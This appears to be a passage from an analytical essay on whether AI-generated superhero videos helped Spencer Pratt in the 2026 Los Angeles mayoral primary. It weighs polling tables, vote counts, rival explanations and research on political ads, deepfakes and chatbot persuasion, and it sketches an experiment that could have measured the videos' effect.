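A survey by another pollster, Tavern Research, falls between the two. It ran from May 1 to May 4, ending the day before Curran posted the Batman video. Abundance Network's *May LA Mayoral Primary Polling Memo* (2026), written for the advocacy group that commissioned the survey, puts Pratt's favourable rating at 26% and his unfavourable rating at 42%. If the two pollsters' figures are comparable, the share of voters who disliked him rose by 15 percentage points over the next three weeks, while the share who liked him barely changed. They may not be fully comparable, since Tavern let people answer that they were "not familiar with the name". Still, Pratt does not seem to have become more popular during the weeks when the AI videos were hardest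 to avoid.

According to TheWrap's *Will Hollywood Vote for Spencer Pratt?*, Pratt raised more than $2.7 million of his $3.2 million total between April 19 and May 16. No individual could give more than $1,800, so he must have had at least 1,500 donors in those four weeks. But the Batman video appeared more than halfway through that period, and the Los Angeles Times reported a "huge influx" of contributions after the televised debate on May 6. Pratt also released his filmed advertisement with the Airstream trailer during those weeks. Campaign filings date the larger donations, so they could show whether the influx began on May 5 or May 7, but a two-day difference would be weak evidence of what caused it.

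The evidence on followers is weaker. Pratt already had more than a million before he ran. The Democratic Strategist (2026) quotes, and then questions, an admiring account in which his social media following "swelled" and his rallies "grew louder".

Enthusiasm for Pratt's campaign is hard to measure. Mark DiCamillo, who directs the Berkeley IGS polls, said Pratt was "generating a lot of enthusiasm in the primary", and Rick Klein of ABC News told Haskell that the campaign was energising people at the grassroots in a new way. Barth (2026) reported in *More Votes Cast for LA Mayor Than Governor* that more people voted for mayor than for governor in all 15 city council districts, which she called unusual. This shows interest in the race but does not necessarily show support for Pratt, because the pattern also held in districts he lost badly, and a polarising candidate also brings out his opponents.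 When TheWrap surveyed 180 of its Los Angeles readers, several Bass voters said they chose her mainly to stop Pratt.

### The polls before and after the Batman video

Pratt's support in polls roughly doubled, from about 10% in March to about 22% in May, but this alone doesn't show that the videos won him votes. Much of the rise came from undecided voters making up their minds, which helped all the leading candidates. Emerson College Polling's *Bass leads primary for LA Mayor with 30% support* reports that between March and May Pratt gained 12 points, Bass 10 and Raman 10, while the undecided share fell from 51% to 16%.

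A fairer comparison leaves out undecided voters. UCLA Luskin's *Volatility Ahead in LA Mayor's Race* reported 11% support for Pratt with 40% undecided, which gives him 18% of decided voters (11 ÷ 60). Emerson's May poll had him at 22% with 16% undecided, or 26% of decided voters (22 ÷ 84). By this measure, his support grew by about eight points rather than doubling.

The table repeats the calculation for the other polls. The first row comes from Emerson College Polling's *California 2026 Poll* (2026). Later rows include Cygnal's *LA Mayor Poll* (2026), a Plymouth Union Public survey published by Townhall (2026), and a McLaughlin & Associates poll for the California Post, also covered by Townhall (2026). All figures except the dates and sample sizes are percentages.

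| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Bass | Raman | Pratt | Undecided | Pratt among decided voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson | March 7–9 | 350 | 20 | 9 | 10 | 51 | 20 |
| Berkeley IGS | March 9–15 | 840 | 25 | 17 | 14 | 26 | 19 |
| UCLA Luskin | March 15–29 | 813 | 25 | 9 | 11 | 40 | 18 |
| Tavern Research | May 1–4 | 531 | 22 | 16 | 18 | 29 | 25 |
| Emerson | May 9–10 | 350 | 30 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 26 |
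| Plymouth Union Public | May 14–18 | 600 | 23.5 | 12.7 | 21.2 | 31.2 | 31 |
| Cygnal | May 15–18 | 500 | 25 | 18 | 22 | 25 | 29 |
| Berkeley IGS | May 19–24 | 1,351 | 26 | 25 | 22 | 10 | 24 |
| McLaughlin | May 26–28 | 400 | 29.5 | 23.4 | 30.1 | Not reported | At least 30 |
| Primary result | June 2 | – | 34.3 | 29.0 | 25.5 | – | 25.5 |

The Tavern poll is the most informative. It was taken before the Batman video existed, and Pratt had 25% of decided voters, close to the 25.5% of the vote he received on June 2. On these numbers, he made his gains between late March and the start of May. By Semafor's dates, Curran was just starting to make videos about him when Tavern finished its interviews.

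The polls are too imprecise to rule out an effect, though. About 377 people in Tavern's sample and 294 in Emerson's May sample named a candidate. Pratt's share of decided voters therefore has a margin of error of roughly 6 points in Tavern's poll, allowing for its weighting, and 5 in Emerson's. The change between the polls has a larger margin, about 8 points, because it combines both errors. The measured change was less than one point, so Pratt could have gained nearly 9 points or lost 7 in the week of the video and the debate.

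The calculation also assumes that undecided voters will split the same way as decided ones, but Emerson's May poll suggests otherwise. When Emerson pressed undecided voters to choose, Pratt gained one point and Raman gained four, leaving both at 23%.

Differences in polling methods add more uncertainty. UCLA Luskin's pollster interviewed people by phone and online in English and Spanish, Emerson offered its survey only in English, and Tavern contacted people by text message. Emerson also weighted its March poll by gender, age and education, then added race, region and party registration for its May poll. Adding party registration could easily shift a Republican's measured support by a few points in a city with so few Republicans.

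Pratt's result also depended on how the question was asked. Tavern first asked people to choose from the full list of candidates, and Pratt got 15% with 46% unsure, or 28% of decided voters. Later in the same survey, it offered only the five best-known names, and he got the 18% shown in the table, or 25% of decided voters. A county voter survey described in LMU's *Fernando Guerra Discusses 2026 L.A. County Voter Poll Results* had the most extreme result, with Raman first at 32.5%, Bass at 17%, the leftist candidate Rae Huang just behind Bass, and Pratt lower still.

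The Cygnal and McLaughlin polls both gave Pratt a larger share of decided voters than he won in June. Cygnal has worked for Republican candidates, and McLaughlin conducted its poll for a newspaper sympathetic to Pratt. Berkeley IGS, which had the biggest sample, came closer to the result. In its two surveys, his share of decided voters rose from 19% to 24% over ten weeks. That is probably the best estimate of his growth in the spring, but other events in the campaign may also have contributed to it.

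### The count and the runoff

Pratt led Raman by about 40,000 votes on election night. Raman later overtook him, and she led by more than 21,000 when news organisations projected that she would reach the runoff, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Angelenos react to Nithya Raman surging past Spencer Pratt* (2026). Her final lead was 29,804. Bass finished with 292,593 votes, Raman with 247,781 and Pratt with 217,977.

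Late-counted ballots decided the outcome. The countywide total was 1,318,466 ballots on June 3, according to the Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk's *Semi-Final Results Announced for the 2026 Statewide Direct Primary Election* (2026), and 2,227,461 when the county certified the results on June 26, according to its *Certified Election Results for the 2026 Statewide Direct Primary Election* (2026). Officials therefore counted about 41% of the ballots after the first night.

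Pratt gained votes in every update, but Raman gained them faster. CBS News' *Pratt's lead over Raman continues to shrink in LA mayor's race* shows his share falling from 29% to 28.2% between Thursday and Friday of that week, while hers rose from 23% to 24.9%. Age explains at least some of this shift. Younger people tend to return their ballots later, and in Emerson's May poll, Raman led Pratt 31% to 13% among voters under 40 and trailed him 6% to 25% among those over 60. CalMatters' *Pratt out, Raman in* (2026) reported that some of Pratt's supporters explained the shift with conspiracy theories instead.

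The slow count also affected early judgments about the AI videos. Time published Schneid's article, with a headline saying that the videos had "boosted" Pratt's campaign, on June 3, when he was still second. Many people had already read that he was a breakthrough by the time the count showed that his share of the vote was ordinary for a Republican in Los Angeles.

Donald Trump won 26.5% of the city's vote in 2024, one point more than Pratt won in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Who loved Bass, Raman and Pratt the most?* (2026). Pratt's share gives little support to his claim on Fox News in May that "My supporters are all Democrats", quoted in Delfin's *Democrats Are Ditching Karen Bass* (2026). The two totals don't prove that the same people voted for both men, since far more people vote for president than in a June primary, and some Trump voters surely chose someone else. But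 if the videos had converted large numbers of Democrats, Pratt should have done better than Trump, unless he also lost many Republicans.

In Emerson's first poll, in March, only 29% of Republicans supported Pratt, and 37% were undecided. He could have gone from there to a quarter of the city mainly by becoming the candidate Republicans had heard of. Fernando Guerra, who directs the Center for the Study of Los Angeles at Loyola Marymount University, thought party was the real obstacle, whatever Pratt's campaign did. In NOTUS's *'Like a Rapper in a Country Bar'*, he described the city's partisan divide as "an 85-15 split."

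The results by neighbourhood support this reading. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. divided* (2026), an analysis of partial results, found that Pratt led in many of the neighbourhoods that had backed Rick Caruso in 2022. McLaughlin's poll had put Pratt first among Hispanic voters, with 33%, but it surveyed only about 108 of them, so that figure could have been off by nine points or more. The Miami Herald reported that Bass carried 35 Latino-majority neighbourhoods in the election, Raman seven and Pratt one, Harbor City, which is 51% Latino. If the cartoon with the Spanish pun on Bass's name won over Latino voters, they were too few or too scattered to show up in those results.

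Raman won the November runoff with 617,168 votes to Bass's 506,099, or 54.9% to 45.1%. Bass's defeat may not have been a delayed effect of the videos Curran made in May, which portrayed her as the Joker, Darth Vader and Thanos. She was already in trouble before the Joker video. In early May, Tavern put Raman ahead of her by 53% to 47% in a head-to-head estimate based on a small sample and some statistical modelling. The Joker video also portrayed Raman as a puppet.

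### Other explanations for Pratt's rise

By mid-May, Pratt's conventionally filmed Airstream advertisement had 14 million views, more than any AI video he had shared. In it, he says of Bass and Raman, "They don't have to live in the mess they've created." *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race* reports that Meghan Daum, the columnist who had endorsed Pratt, said the advertisement worked better than the superhero videos.

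Unlike Curran's videos, this advertisement could have contributed to the support that the Tavern poll measured, because it came out in late April, before the poll. Nobody tested it on voters either, and its central claim, that Pratt lived in the trailer, was false. If one video won him votes by misleading people, it was more likely this one than any made with AI.

The debate took place the day after Curran posted the Batman video. Matt Klink, the Republican consultant, said Pratt had been "kind of a laughingstock" when he announced his candidacy, but surprised people at the debate by offering solutions. Klink expected the debate to persuade voters, but didn't expect the Batman and *Star Wars* videos to. Emerson began its May poll three days after the debate, so the poll can't separate the debate's effect from that of the Batman video.

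Bass's allies may also have helped Pratt through union-funded attack advertisements that seemed designed to appeal to Republicans. During the debate, Raman said Bass and Pratt were both trying to knock her out in the primary, which they denied. The Berkeley figures, in which Pratt gained among Republicans and became more disliked by everyone else, fit what one would expect if the unions were trying to help him. They also fit the expected effect of any other publicity that presented him as a conservative to a Democratic city, including the videos.

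Trump's support probably worked in the same way. It could bring wavering Republicans to Pratt in a crowded primary but also put off the moderate Democrats he needed to beat Raman. In Tavern's sample, 77% of likely voters had an unfavourable view of Trump. Sources disagree about whether he endorsed Pratt. Schneid wrote that he had, while Fortune (2026) described a "nod of approval — if not an outright endorsement". In the second half of May, Trump said he would like to see Pratt do well.

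Karen North, a digital media scholar, argued to Schneid that Pratt rose because his message about the fire reached people who were already angry. In her account, the videos packaged that message well but did not create the anger. UCLA Luskin's research supports the claim that the anger already existed. The share of residents who viewed Bass unfavourably rose from 32% in 2024 to 49% a few weeks after the fires of January 2025. John McLaughlin, whose poll had Pratt in the lead, also said that "the negatives on Bass" were driving the race.

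### Did AI cost him votes?

Bill Scher, the politics editor of Washington Monthly, argued a week after the primary that AI had hurt Pratt. He pointed out that Pratt was strong in the same places as Caruso, especially the wealthy Westside, but Caruso had won 36% in the June 2022 primary. Bass and Raman had avoided AI, and Raman ended one of her advertisements with the line "No AI was used in the making of this video." Scher reasoned that because most Americans are worried about AI, an AI advertisement is likely to make ordinary voters suspicious. He added that if critics need fake pictures to attack a city, it may be in better shape than they suggest.

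The comparison with Caruso is the weakest part of Scher's argument. Scher calls him a Republican, but Caruso had left the party and ran as a Democrat. He also had a fortune to spend and, unlike Pratt, didn't have to answer for praise from Trump. Those differences can easily account for the ten-point gap even if the AI videos had no effect. The comparison does show that a critic of the city's leadership could win a larger share of the Los Angeles vote than Pratt did.

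Scher's point about suspicion has more support. In Emerson's March poll, 57% of California voters said they were more concerned than excited about AI, and 20% said the reverse. Scher disliked the videos, but even Daum, who wanted Pratt to win, had warned that they would be "repellent to the undecided voters Pratt needs to catch". But people who worry about AI in general may not hold it against a candidate whose fans use it, and Pratt's share of decided voters did not clearly fall after the videos appeared. Scher conceded that one mayoral campaign was too little evidence for sweeping conclusions.

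The opposite argument is that the videos made Pratt a contender. He was a Republican in Los Angeles who had never held office, and a month before the primary nearly a third of likely voters did not recognise his name. By June he was competing for second place, and Schneid credited the videos with some of Pratt's online momentum. The videos also gave national reporters something to write about. Such coverage brings an obscure candidate donors, invitations and volunteers, which would not show up in a poll taken the following weekend.

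This explains his fame more persuasively than his vote. Before the Batman video, the Tavern poll had Pratt in second place, two points ahead of Raman, but he finished third. Perhaps the videos kept him at 25%, and without Curran he would have faded further, as novelty candidates often do. The polls are compatible with that, but nobody has produced evidence for it.

Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky and a prominent critic of Trump, was more certain that AI had influenced voters in his own race. He lost his primary in May to Ed Gallrein. Super PACs ran many AI-generated advertisements in the race, and both sides complained about them. One advertisement accused Massie of being in a "throuple" with the Democratic congresswomen Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, and showed an AI version of him escorting the two women into a room. Massie told NBC that many voters had been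 misinformed and that the material was "very effective on the Boomers".

Massie offered no measurements to support his claim. Losing candidates have an obvious reason to blame their opponents' advertising, and he had also fallen out with a president whom most Republican primary voters liked. His claim is at least plausible for that advertisement, since older viewers might mistake a shot of three people entering a room for real footage. But it has little bearing on the Batman video, which could hardly have worked by misinforming anyone.

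### Research on AI video and voting

Brendan Nyhan, a Dartmouth political scientist who co-wrote a report on AI and persuasion, told the Los Angeles Times that "there's a lot more fear about the effects of AI in politics than evidence" (also quoted in Dartmouth's *AI has invaded LA mayor's race*, 2026). He thought campaigns used AI images mainly to reach their base, and that the images did little to persuade people who were undecided or might not vote.

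Research on ordinary political advertising makes his view likely. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published the results of 59 experiments in which about 34,000 people watched either advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign or a placebo. On average, an advertisement changed people's choice of candidate by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. If the Batman video had had that effect on every primary voter, Pratt would have gained about 6,000 votes, but he missed the runoff by nearly 30,000.

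A good video might help a first-time candidate more than the average campaign ad does. In a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman estimated that campaign contact and advertising have no persuasive effect, on average, in American general elections. They thought persuasion was easier in primaries, where voters cannot simply choose their own party's candidate. The Los Angeles ballot did not list parties, and three in ten likely voters were undecided at the start of May, so conditions were very favorable for persuasion.

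Most experiments on AI video have used deepfakes that people might believe. In a 2021 study, Tom Dobber and colleagues showed 278 Dutch participants a doctored clip of a Christian Democratic leader. Those who saw it thought less of him, but not of his party. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren on several thousand Americans. Nearly half of those who saw a deepfake believed it, but the same stories were about as convincing as text or audio. The experiment with homemade deepfakes, which found the largest effect, also used false scandals. Voters who believe a false scandal have a new reason to vote against the politician. The Batman video gave voters no new reason because it repeated, in a funnier form, a complaint they had heard before.

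The strongest recent evidence that AI can change votes comes from studies of chatbots. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that a short conversation with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and similar chatbots had larger effects in Canada and Poland. The chatbots persuaded people mainly by presenting facts and evidence, which were mostly absent from Curran's videos. Existing research covers advertisements and deception, but no published experiment appears to have tested how obviously fictional AI videos made by supporters, like those for Pratt, affect how people vote.

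### How researchers could have measured the effect

Researchers could have filled that gap in Los Angeles with an inexpensive experiment. In the second week of May, when voters had ballots at home but few had returned them, they could have recruited registered voters and asked whom they supported. They could then have shown the Batman video to one randomly chosen group, the Airstream advertisement to another, and an unrelated clip to a third. Because random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects, including whether they watched the debate, any later difference in their choices could be attributed to the videos.

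The researchers would need to question participants again a week or two later, because the effects of political advertising fade quickly. They could also check public records of who voted, to help tell whether new votes came from people who switched to Pratt or from people who would otherwise have stayed at home. A fourth group could watch the video with an AI label or with a statement that the campaign had not made it.

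The main difficulty is size. Suppose 25% of the control group supports Pratt. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of a given size by the usual statistical standard, each group needs about this many people:

| True effect on Pratt's support | People needed per group | If earlier answers explain 80% of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,200 | 240 |
| 3 points | 3,300 | 650 |
| 1 point | 29,400 | 5,900 |

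The last column shows why the researchers should ask participants about voting before showing them anything. Most people give the same answer twice, so accounting for the first answer removes much of the random variation. A study with 700 people per group, about half the size of Berkeley's May sample, could then have detected a three-point effect. Almost no one could have afforded a study large enough to detect an effect the size of the average presidential advertisement's.

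An experiment can show the video to a random sample of people, but on X people came across it or looked for it, and many who looked for it already supported Pratt. If the people the video could persuade rarely saw it, the average effect in the experiment would overstate the video's actual effect. Researchers would have to combine the result with a survey of which voters had watched the video by choice.

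Pratt's campaign could have run a more realistic test by paying to show the video in randomly chosen precincts and comparing the official results there with those elsewhere. The county publishes results by precinct, so the test would not have relied on what people told pollsters. But voters in the other precincts could have seen the video on X or the news, so the comparison would have measured only the effect of the extra showings. The test would also have turned a fan's video into a paid advertisement.
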